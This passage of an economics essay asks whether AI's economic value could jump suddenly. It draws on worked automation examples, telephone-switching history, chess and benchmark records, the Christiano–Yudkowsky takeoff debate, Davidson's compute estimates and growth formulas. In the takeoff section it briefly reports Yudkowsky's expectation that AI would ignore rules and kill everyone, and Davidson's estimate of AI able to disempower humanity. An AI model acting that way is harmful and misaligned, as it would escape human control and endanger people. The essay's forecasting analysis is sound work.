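The AI with a reviewer is more profitable than the clerk above 70 per cent reliability, and the AI alone is more profitable still above about 96.7 per cent. The insurer's profit per claim stays at 40 until reliability reaches 70 per cent, rises by 1 for each further percentage point up to 96.7 per cent, and then rises by 10 per point up to 100. Partial automation therefore adds 27 to the profit per claim over nearly 27 points of reliability, and full replacement adds another 33 over the last 3.3 points.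 Premise 2 is too strong, but much of the value does come from the last few points of reliability.

Value never jumps, however, because the insurer switches when the two options are worth the same. If dropping the reviewer were worth 5 more at that point, the insurer should have dropped her sooner. If a firm can choose freely among options that improve smoothly, its value also improves smoothly, however different the options are, because the maximum of several continuous functions is continuous.

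Having a reviewer available also delays full replacement. With only the clerk to fall back on, the insurer would start using the AI unattended at 94 per cent reliability, but with the reviewer it waits until 96.7 per cent. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, review is better than the clerk only when the AI is more than about 84 per cent reliable, and the insurer stops using review at 96.3 per cent.

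The insurer can smooth the curve further by having the reviewer check only some of the claims. Checking a claim is worth its cost of 30 if the claim's chance of failure is more than one in 30. Suppose the insurer can predict each claim's chance of failure, and these chances are spread evenly between zero and twice the average. It would leave a sixth of the claims unchecked at an average reliability of 90 per cent, a third at 95 per cent, half at 96.7 per cent, and all of them from 98.3 per cent. At 96.7 per cent, a claim would be worth about 74 on average instead of 67. The kink there disappears because the slope increases gradually from about 1 to 10 as the reviewer checks fewer claims.

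This works only if the insurer can tell which claims are risky. Checking a random sample gives it a mixture of the two options, so it earns no more than it would from the better one alone. Random checks are still useful, because they're how a firm would find out what R is.

### Why the switch itself adds no productivity

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the American economy since 1950. In their model, either people or machines can do each task. Let ψₖ be the amount of the task that one unit of capital produces and ψₗ the amount that one unit of labour produces, and let r and w be what a unit of each costs. A firm uses machines when

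ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w

which means that a dollar spent on machines buys at least as much of the task as a dollar spent on labour. If all four quantities change continuously, the firm switches when the two sides are equal. At that moment a dollar buys exactly as much as before, so the switch adds no productivity.

The gain comes after the switch, because machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference has been at least 3 percentage points a year. Suppose that a task costs 100 with either method on the day of the switch, that people's productivity and pay stay the same, and that the machine gets 3 per cent cheaper every year. The firm then saves 26 per task after ten years and half the original cost after 23. Because the savings start at zero and grow gradually, a graph of them over time has a kink at the switch.

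Such gains add up. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain) by 2023. The figure is rough, since they call the paper preliminary and identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they describe as heroic. The result about the switch assumes smooth progress but doesn't rely on those data.

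If a new AI system cut the cost of doing a task by machine from 120 to 70 overnight, a firm that had been paying people 100 to do it would save 30. Value would jump, but only because capability had jumped, which premise 1 rules out. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Pascual Restrepo makes a related distinction. When the supply of computing hardware limits automation, wages follow continuous paths and workers have time to move. When automation is limited by algorithms, which can improve in leaps, inequality may rise sharply.

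### Licences, reorganisation and bundles

A licensing rule can cause a real jump in value even if capability rises smoothly. Suppose the law requires a person to check every claim until the AI reaches 99 per cent reliability. The insurer earns 69 per claim just below that level and 90 just above it. The argument about freely chosen options doesn't apply here, because the law had forbidden the better option. The further the legal standard is above the point where the insurer would choose to switch, the larger the jump. If the standard is below that point, there is no jump. People can partly anticipate this kind of threshold because the rule is public.

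Reorganisation costs can make running profit jump at the switch to full automation, but the jump disappears once those costs are included. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year and would have to spend 300,000 on new procedures before it could do without reviewers. Spread over five years and ignoring interest, that is 6 per claim. If the insurer expects no further progress, it waits until unattended use is worth 6 more per claim than review, which happens at a reliability of 97.3 per cent. Its running profit then jumps from 67 to 73 per claim, but the extra 6 only pays back what it spent on the new procedures.

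Profit can also jump because a firm switches late. If the insurer realises only when reliability reaches 99 per cent that it could already have dropped the reviewer, its profit rises by 21 on the day it acts. A quicker competitor would have reached the same profit gradually. Aschenbrenner's argument about drop-in workers partly relies on this sort of delay.

Automation that pays only in bundles looks like a better candidate for a jump. Gans and Goldfarb show that a firm may have to automate several tasks together even when machines improve smoothly. In the four-task job above, suppose the worker alone produces 100 units, each worth 1, and each machine costs 145. One machine as good as the worker raises output to 237, which leaves 92 after paying for the machine, less than the 100 the firm gets with none. Two machines raise output to 400, which leaves 110. As the machines improve, the firm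 goes straight from none to two when their quality reaches about 98.7 per cent of the worker's.

When quality reaches 98.7 per cent, the number of machines jumps from zero to two, but profit only has a kink. With two machines of that quality, the firm earns the same 100 as it did without them. From there, profit rises by about 8 for each further percentage point of quality.

The need to check AI's work can also make the benefit of automating one step depend on whether AI does the steps next to it. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models a job as a sequence of steps that a person can do by hand or give to AI. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the final result and has the AI try again if it is wrong. A longer chain is more likely to fail, but the person doesn't have to check the steps in between.

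Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give an example with three steps. If each step is handled separately, the cheapest option is to do the first two by hand and use AI for the third, at a total cost of 35.4. Giving all three to AI costs 15.6, even though AI succeeds at the middle step 30 per cent of the time. The whole chain needs about four attempts on average, but each attempt requires only one cheap check. The result depends on a check that finds every failure before it does harm, and the insurer might not have one.

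In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a number between 0 and 1 measures the quality of AI, and a job has one step that is easy for AI and one that is hard. Up to a quality of 0.5, the firm does everything by hand at a cost of 14. It then uses AI for the easy step, and the cost gradually falls to 10.3. At a quality of about 0.92, the firm switches to having AI do both steps as a chain. The cost is still 10.3 at the switch, but it falls to 4 as quality approaches 1. An improvement just above this threshold is worth nearly 30 times as much as an equal one just below it. Demirer and colleagues prove more generally that the lowest cost changes continuously as AI improves, while the benefit of further improvement usually jumps each time the firm reorganises the work.

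So bundling can create a payoff threshold as the term is used here, though it takes the form of a kink followed by a steep rise. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes another way a threshold can arise. Doing one task makes people better at related ones. If machines can do only a few tasks in such a cluster, workers keep doing some of those few by hand to stay good at the rest, so the machines add little or nothing. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because the firm can then use the machines fully. This is some of the best theoretical support for premise 2, and it could apply to many professions in which people learn by doing routine work.

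Evidence suggests that firms already automate in chains. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do, Anthropic's data on what people use it for, and the usual order of steps in business processes and occupations. They found that the steps done by AI tend to be consecutive, and that AI was more likely to do a similar step in jobs where it also did the neighbouring steps. This pattern doesn't show whether a firm automated a chain all at once or one step at a time, since either could produce it.

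### When jobs jump and profits don't

At 96.7 per cent reliability, the insurer is indifferent between keeping its reviewers and dismissing them. Dismissing them causes a sudden loss of jobs but no jump in profit, which stays at 67. Spending on review falls from 30 per claim to nothing, but mistakes now cost an average of 30 per claim, since one claim in 30 fails and each failure costs 900.

In the two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, even the amount of paid work stays the same at the switch. Just before it, the worker spends 6 units of time doing the hard step and 4.3 checking the easy one. Just after it, she spends all 10.3 checking the chain, which is a very different job at the same cost to her employer. In their 2025 draft, they warned that small advances in AI may have little effect until a tipping point, after which labour demand and the structure of jobs may shift abruptly.

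Pay can fall suddenly in a similar way. In Autor and Thompson's model in *Expertise*, automation raises an expert's wage as long as the job still requires some of her expertise. When a small further advance automates the last task that requires it, her wage falls and many less expert workers suddenly enter the job. A reader of Imas's essay expected the same pattern for white-collar workers, whose value would keep rising until it suddenly dropped.

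This makes employment and usage figures unreliable evidence for a jump in value. A firm that replaces a whole department in one month may have gained very little that month. Flat profits just after a switch also don't show that the switch was unimportant, since profit can still rise afterward, in the insurer's case by a further 33 per claim.

### Ninety years of telephone switching

Telephone operators once connected every call by hand, a narrow task that a machine could do. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace how AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system, automated it. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors had a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced the last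 local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

According to a history by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, AT&T's Bell companies didn't reply when the inventor Strowger offered them his automatic switching system. Their managers valued the flexibility and intelligence of human operators, and at first used automatic switches only as a stopgap in places too small to justify an operator.

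As a telephone exchange gains subscribers, the number of possible connections grows much faster. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. Manual switching became slow and expensive in big cities, and AT&T knew this by the 1900s. But call switching affected nearly everything else the company did, including its equipment, prices, accounting and billing. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that automation began only after AT&T had adapted the business and the technology to each other. Even then, mechanical switching paid only in larger markets, so it spread as the machines improved and towns grew.

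Replacing telephone operators with machines took decades across the country, but the change could be sudden for the operators in a given exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that AT&T mechanised over half of the network between 1920 and 1940. This eliminated most operator jobs in the cities where it happened, but young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to find work, because clerical and service jobs grew. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the women already working as operators fared worst, and ten years later were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

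AT&T's reason for switching closely fits Jones and Tonetti's result, because it was about changing the slope of the company's costs. Feigenbaum and Gross write that AT&T aimed to slow cost growth in large markets, not to lower costs immediately.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it may be a poor guide to other firms, though Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation, if anything, encouraged it to invest in machines, because it could use the investment to justify higher prices. The bigger uncertainty is how much reorganisation AI will require. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast telephone switching with hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics, which spread quickly because farmers and doctors had to change little else. Drop-in AI workers might spread that quickly too, and many local switches from human workers to AI could then happen within a few years of each other.

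## How far apart nearly human and fully human performance are

If thousands of firms replaced their human workers within a year or two of each other, the economy could change very quickly even if no single firm's profits jumped. Premise 4 gives a reason to expect the replacements to happen that close together. If the step from the best partial automation to full replacement is small, systems that need a person's help this year might work without it next year, in many jobs at once.

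### The market for human work

The case for a human-competition threshold starts from how much of the world's work people still do. Makers of a machine slightly better than people would win the market for work, as LED makers won the market for lighting when their bulbs overtook older ones. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, puts world output at about $100 trillion a year and estimates that about half of it pays for human labour.

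A $50 trillion market produces a jump in value only if most of it becomes open to AI at nearly the same level of capability. AI Impacts replies that people vary in skill and that a machine's lead over them varies by task, and both are reasons to doubt that this would happen.

If the quality of 1,000 translators is spread evenly between 50 and 100 on some scale, software that improves by 5 points a year overtakes 100 of them a year and needs ten years to overtake them all. If their quality ranged only from 90 to 95, it would overtake them all in one year. Each translator is overtaken on a particular day in both cases, but only the narrow range produces anything close to a sudden change for the whole profession.

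Translators also do several kinds of work. Software might be better than a translator at instruction manuals years before it is better at contracts, and it might take longer still to learn when to call the client about an ambiguous clause. There would then be a series of small thresholds, and a translation agency could give the manuals to the software as soon as it passed the first. This argument is weaker for jobs that are hard to split, such as driving a taxi.

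### How wide the human range is

Some people think the range of human intelligence is very narrow. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a hypothetical scale on which flatworms score 10, rats 30, chimpanzees 60, the least intelligent people 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. If computers matched rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035 and the least intelligent people in 2050, at that rate they would match the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. The scale is based on the idea that human brains differ little from one another compared with how much they differ from the brains of other animals.

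AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* explains why the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI can easily move from one level of human ability to another. A car with a cut fuel line is almost identical to a working car, and a mechanic who knows the design can fix it in an hour, but that doesn't make it easy for an inventor to build a first working car. Likewise, some people may think less well than others because something has gone wrong in a design that works. AI developers can then learn little from the similarity of their brains about how hard it is to get from one level to the other. AI Impacts' extreme example is that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed the performance of dead people long ago without quickly surpassing that of living people.

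The historical record also counts against a narrow range. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) attributes the narrow-range view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and contrasts it with Grace's data, in which computers took decades to get from mediocre to brilliant in many fields.

In chess, which has the longest record, computers could beat beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, but took about 49 more years to beat everyone (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and another beat the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994 (AI Impacts, *The range of human intelligence*). In the video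 game StarCraft, AI took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020).

Computers crossed the human range much faster in image recognition than in chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) looks at a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Computers took over 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one. This may be because training on one classification task improves people less than a lifetime of chess does.

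The chess figures also show that programs can overtake one person much faster than they overtake everyone. Human ratings on the Elo scale, which measures players by their results against each other, run from about 800 to 2,882. Programs that covered that range in 49 years gained about 42 points a year on average. A program rated 50 points below a particular player would expect to score 43 per cent against her, and one rated 50 points above would expect 57 per cent. At the average pace, programs gained those 100 points in less than two and a half years, so a player could go from usually winning to usually losing in that time, decades before the champion did.

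These histories suggest that the human range is wide, but they are weaker evidence that AI will take decades to cross it in future. Small teams with slow computers did much of the early work, and AI could cross even a wide range quickly if progress is fast enough. Most of the cases are also games, which have a single score for performance, while office jobs don't.

### The fast crossings of 2025 and 2026

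Recent tests have gone from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in months. In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best system at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, the technology news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved before.

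Those two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections may have raised the later score somewhat, but they seem unlikely to explain most of the rise. The test also doesn't cover the full range from novice to champion, because most people couldn't solve any of the problems. AI systems had therefore passed nearly everyone at this kind of mathematics before they scored well on the test.

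ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to a test of ordinary human ability, because people can solve every puzzle in it. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and manages its memory. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models, but the higher score came from one with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33 that separated Astra from Opus 5. This gives premise 4 some support, since a system that looks well short of full marks may need only better surrounding software to get there. It also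 means that whether a model is "nearly human" depends partly on the software around it. An employer who builds good software around a weaker model may be able to use it earlier, which would spread the gains over time.

Neither test measures how much the improvement was worth. Firms can't sell solved puzzles, and the last tenth of a test may be easier or harder to complete than the last tenth of a job.

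### Would a slightly worse system do nearly as much?

Christiano argues that a cruder system will come first and have almost as much impact, which avoids the question of how wide the human range is. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he turned this argument into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in 2021, and the two then debated it. He had already argued the matter in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, like the Industrial Revolution.

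Yudkowsky agreed that a transformative AI will always have some weaker precursor, but said it might come far too late to matter. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these weren't slightly slower aeroplanes. If the precursor to a transformative AI arrives only a few days earlier, nobody has time to build a business on it.

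Christiano answered that investors wouldn't leave such a gap. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train a less capable one that could still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He thinks big leaps mostly happen when a field goes from a lone programmer to a large laboratory, and he explained the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, in this way. He expected AI as a whole to attract too much money for that to happen again. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

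They disagreed more deeply about whether the worse system would have almost as much impact. Yudkowsky objected that having 19 of the 20 key ideas behind a system doesn't give you 95 per cent of its ability. He said AlphaGo added little to existing techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also argued that 95 per cent of the ability doesn't give you 95 per cent of the results. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them. He asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

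These examples don't all support a payoff threshold. AlphaGo's leap, if it was one, was in playing strength, so it counts against premise 1 rather than for premise 4. Amazon's size has a lot to do with shoppers and sellers going where the others already are. AlphaFold 2 fits best, because a laboratory either trusts a predicted shape enough to skip the experiment or doesn't. Even so, Christiano guessed that its economic value was small, and Yudkowsky himself said it hadn't yet had much effect on the wider world.

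Yudkowsky estimated that a chimpanzee has at least 95 per cent of the machinery of a human brain but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's impact. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and offspring, not usefulness. He argued that AI developers will try to make every version useful, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more capable. AI Impacts similarly thinks it would be possible to make agents with chimp-sized brains that were like people but somewhat less able. It also isn't sure that humans owe their success mainly to cleverer individuals, since language lets people share inventions.

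Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point. Evolution selected people for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. So small changes in design can bring very large gains in what a mind can do, whatever evolution was selecting for. That's a good argument that such changes exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find one late and without warning. If they did, the leap would again be in capability.

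His argument about regulation is closer to a true payoff threshold. He believes that in modern economies, cleverness makes a difference only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes years. He therefore expected economic growth to look normal until AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules, at which point he expected it to kill everyone. On this view, the slightly worse system could do a lot, but nobody lets it. Christiano doubted that every country would block better factories, solar panels and robots. Still, he thought a very abrupt transition was likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

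Christiano also argued that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will have been improving its output only modestly, so their departure won't remove a sharp bottleneck. Yudkowsky said this poorly described how cars replaced horses, or how machines replaced people at Go. Christiano's claim holds for the insurer and its reviewers, but it fails where a constraint such as a licensing rule stops a firm from choosing freely.

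Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test. Christiano predicted that the annual income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he'd have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead within two. Christiano complained that someone whose view allows for both outcomes can't claim credit for predicting whatever happens.

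### Davidson's estimate of the gap

In his forecast for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to quantify the gap that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, including a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it.

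He admits that 20 per cent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A figure of 5 per cent might reflect a single success such as driving, and by 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the economy. At 20 per cent, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, so an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power counts as a doubling. He draws on several kinds of evidence about how much more effective compute full automation would require.

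| Evidence | Reasoning | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the AI of 2023 | Full automation might take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and 10²⁷ wouldn't be enough for 20% | less than about 1 billion times |
| Language models | The gap might equal two steps the size of GPT-2 to GPT-3, each about 300 times | about 100,000 times |
| Brain size | A brain ten times as big might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times as big might need 100 times the training | about 100 times |
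| Length of tasks | Full automation might require training on tasks that take months of thought instead of seconds | more than 100,000 times |

Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He based this judgement on weak and conflicting evidence. The IQ estimate, for example, takes a finding that people with 10 per cent bigger brains score about 5 points higher and extends it to a brain ten times as big, which he calls heroic extrapolation.

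The evidence from brains also relies on treating intelligence as a single scale, as *Superintelligence FAQ* does. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about a draft of the report, Davidson gives this as a reason the gap may be larger. AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, such as those with plenty of training data or easily checked answers, and it might take over those long before it could do the rest. He suggests that machines may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, using methods that came nowhere near automating all of them.

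The difficulty of automating part of a job, by contrast, narrows the gap. The tasks in a job depend on each other in complicated ways, and firms usually take decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do a fifth of it. If AI improves too fast for firms to reorganise, a system may have to be almost good enough to do the whole job before a firm can readily use it for part of the job. Premise 2 therefore lends some support to premise 4. Davidson still expects partial automation to come before full automation, though perhaps only slightly.

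He converted this distance into time by estimating how quickly the largest training run would grow. A run's effective compute is the quality of its algorithms, times the computing power a dollar buys, times the dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of all three. He expected human researchers and investors alone to roughly triple effective compute each year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. A more detailed model gave 12 years, which fell to five when he added AI's own contribution to research and the wider economy.

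Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions, and the median transition took about three years. The transition took less than about ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. The median fell partly because a very large gap is impossible in runs where full automation needs relatively little compute, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

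A three-year rise is fast, but it isn't a jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The model couldn't have produced a jump from new ideas, because Davidson assumed that capabilities improve continuously with research. His result therefore shows how steep the rise could be if premise 1 is true, but it isn't evidence for premise 1.

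On these numbers, premise 4 looks wrong about capability but could still be nearly right about time. A 10,000-fold increase in training compute is a large step, and many useful systems could be built along the way. But people currently earn about $40 trillion a year for the remaining 80 per cent of the work, assuming all of it is cognitive. If AI became able to do that work over three years, then each year it would become able to do additional tasks worth an average of more than $13 trillion in annual wages.

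Firms would probably take longer to hand the work over. Davidson guessed that if AI did what people wanted, it would take about ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent. At that pace, work worth about $4 trillion in wages would move to AI each year. He also gave a 15 per cent chance, which he called especially shaky, that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. That outcome would closely resemble Yudkowsky's prediction.

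### What later results add

Nobody can check the 10,000-fold guess yet, because AI that can readily do every cognitive task hasn't arrived. Even the starting point is hard to recognise, since Davidson warned that it would be difficult to measure what share of tasks AI can perform. In 2023 he judged that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of them.

The newer evidence bears on parts of his reasoning. OpenAI's agents are much better at some steps of a research project than at others. This unevenness within a single company's research is evidence for a wide gap, because AI can master some tasks years before others. The agents' success rates also rose a good deal within seven months, so AI may cross even a wide gap quickly. Neither result can be converted into a multiple of training compute.

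The effect of task length is harder to assess. Davidson's estimate of more than 100,000 times applies only if developers must train AI on tasks that take very long stretches of thought. METR's time horizons show that AI can now do some fairly long tasks, but they don't show what a month-long project would require.

Anyone who thinks full automation is near should also expect a small gap, because the gap can't be larger than the distance that remains between today's best systems and full automation. In his post on the draft, Davidson gave a 25 per cent chance that the transition would take less than a year. He would have raised that to 40 per cent if full automation needed about 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms instead of 10³⁶.

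## Weak links in the whole economy

Davidson valued the work that AI might take over at the wages people earn for it today. Those wages measure what employers could save, but not how much more the world would produce, because the work left to people may limit what the rest of the economy can produce. Economists' estimates of the gain in total output range from a few per cent to growth without limit. Much of the difference depends on σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and on how quickly machines take over the last human tasks.

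### When AI simply adds to human output

In the simplest case, AI workers are perfect substitutes for people, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. Christiano used this case to show that growth can look sudden even if nothing about AI changes suddenly. Suppose people produce 1 every year, while AI produces 1/81 in the first year and triples its output every year after that.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
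|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI output grows by 200 per cent every year. Total output grows at that rate multiplied by AI's share of output at the start of the year. That share is only about 1 per cent in year 1, so total output grows by 2 per cent, which is ordinary for a rich country. Four years later the economy doubles in a single year. People who watched only total output would get little warning, but the accounts of the companies selling AI would show the same tripling every year.

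This example has no payoff threshold, because each extra unit of AI output is worth as much as the one before. Total output rises steeply but doesn't jump, even in year 5, when AI catches up with people.

Annual tripling of AI output is also close to the borderline for Christiano's prediction that world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one. In the four years before the one-year doubling, total output grows from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. A little growth in human output would make up the difference. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the one-year doubling would come first and his prediction would fail.

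The example assumes that AI could do any kind of work from the start but was scarce. Premise 2 concerns the opposite case, in which AI is plentiful but can't do every kind of work.

### What the missing tasks cost

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

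He had studied such bottlenecks with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2019. As Jones and Tonetti summarise that work, bottlenecks may limit what automation adds to growth, though growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti's newer model shows how large the limit might be. Divide all the tasks in the economy into two groups, and let A and B be the amounts of each that the economy produces. Total output Y is given by

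Y^(−ρ) = a × A^(−ρ) + b × B^(−ρ), where ρ = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights a and b reflect how important each group is. If σ is below 1, ρ is positive, so A^(−ρ) shrinks towards zero as A grows. Once A is very large, increasing it further barely changes Y, which depends almost entirely on B. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task.

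The equation also gives the gain from doing some tasks perfectly. Divide both sides by Y^(−ρ). The left side becomes 1 and, in competitive markets, the two terms on the right are the shares of national income that the two groups of tasks earn. Call the first group's share s. If machines now do that group's tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes, its term falls to zero and only 1 − s is left. So (new output/old output)^(−ρ) = 1 − s, which means that

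new output/old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinite free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. At this value of σ, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast machine. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain 0.9 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti then consider AI that does everything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour earns about two-thirds of national income, and they assume that half of that pays for such work, so s is one-third. With σ at 0.3, their formula multiplies output by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of just under 19 per cent, although they report it as 18. The table shows how much such gains depend on σ.

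| Share of income the automated tasks earned | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At a σ of 1, infinite productivity in even one task would make output infinite. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from the published version of Jones's essay, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, makes up half of the economy's inputs and raises output by 19 per cent. That matches the table's figure for a σ of 0.2.

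These gains from partial automation are small only compared with the infinite productivity that might follow. On Davidson's figure for world output, a 19 per cent gain across the whole world would add about $19 trillion a year.

### How well economists know σ

Jones and Tonetti can't measure σ directly, so they rely on studies of how firms respond when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital (machines, buildings and equipment). A firm can change its mix of tasks or give some of its workers' tasks to machines. σ covers only the first response, so the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which captures both, should be an upper limit on σ. One survey of the literature puts that elasticity at 0.3 on average, but recent studies have found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

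The higher estimates are consistent with a σ well above 0.3. If σ were 0.7, automating a third of the economy would multiply output by about 2.6 instead of 1.19.

Jones and Tonetti also use the history of computing as evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3 per cent. If computing could easily stand in for other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper. The fall suggests that σ is below 1, but doesn't show how far below.

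### Whether workers can move

The formula holds everything else fixed, including the number of people doing each of the remaining tasks. Suppose σ is 0.3 and people do all the work at first, spread equally over many equally important tasks. Machines with infinite productivity then take over 95 per cent of the tasks. If the people who did those tasks stop working and the others carry on, output rises by a factor of 20^(0.3/0.7), or about 3.6.

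If the displaced people move to the remaining 5 per cent of tasks instead, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many workers and produces 20 times as much. Only these tasks still limit total output, so output rises by a further factor of 20, to about 72 times its original level.

The second figure assumes that a laid-off accountant can rewire an old building or run a kindergarten class as well as the people who do it now, and that everyone doing those jobs has the tools and classrooms they need. The true figure should lie between the two, but they are so far apart that the ease of changing jobs may matter as much as σ.

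Moving displaced workers into the remaining jobs helps less when machines have taken over a smaller part of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive work, the displaced workers earned half of all pay. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were equally productive there, labour in those jobs would double and total output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. Existing capital would still limit output.

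Infinite productivity also hides what happens at the very end, because full automation would then make output infinite. Suppose instead that machines produce 1,000 times as much as people did at each task they take over, and that there are always enough machines. With σ at 0.3 and equal tasks as before, output would be:

| Tasks automated | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move |
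|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 7 | about 610 |
| 99.9% | 19 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

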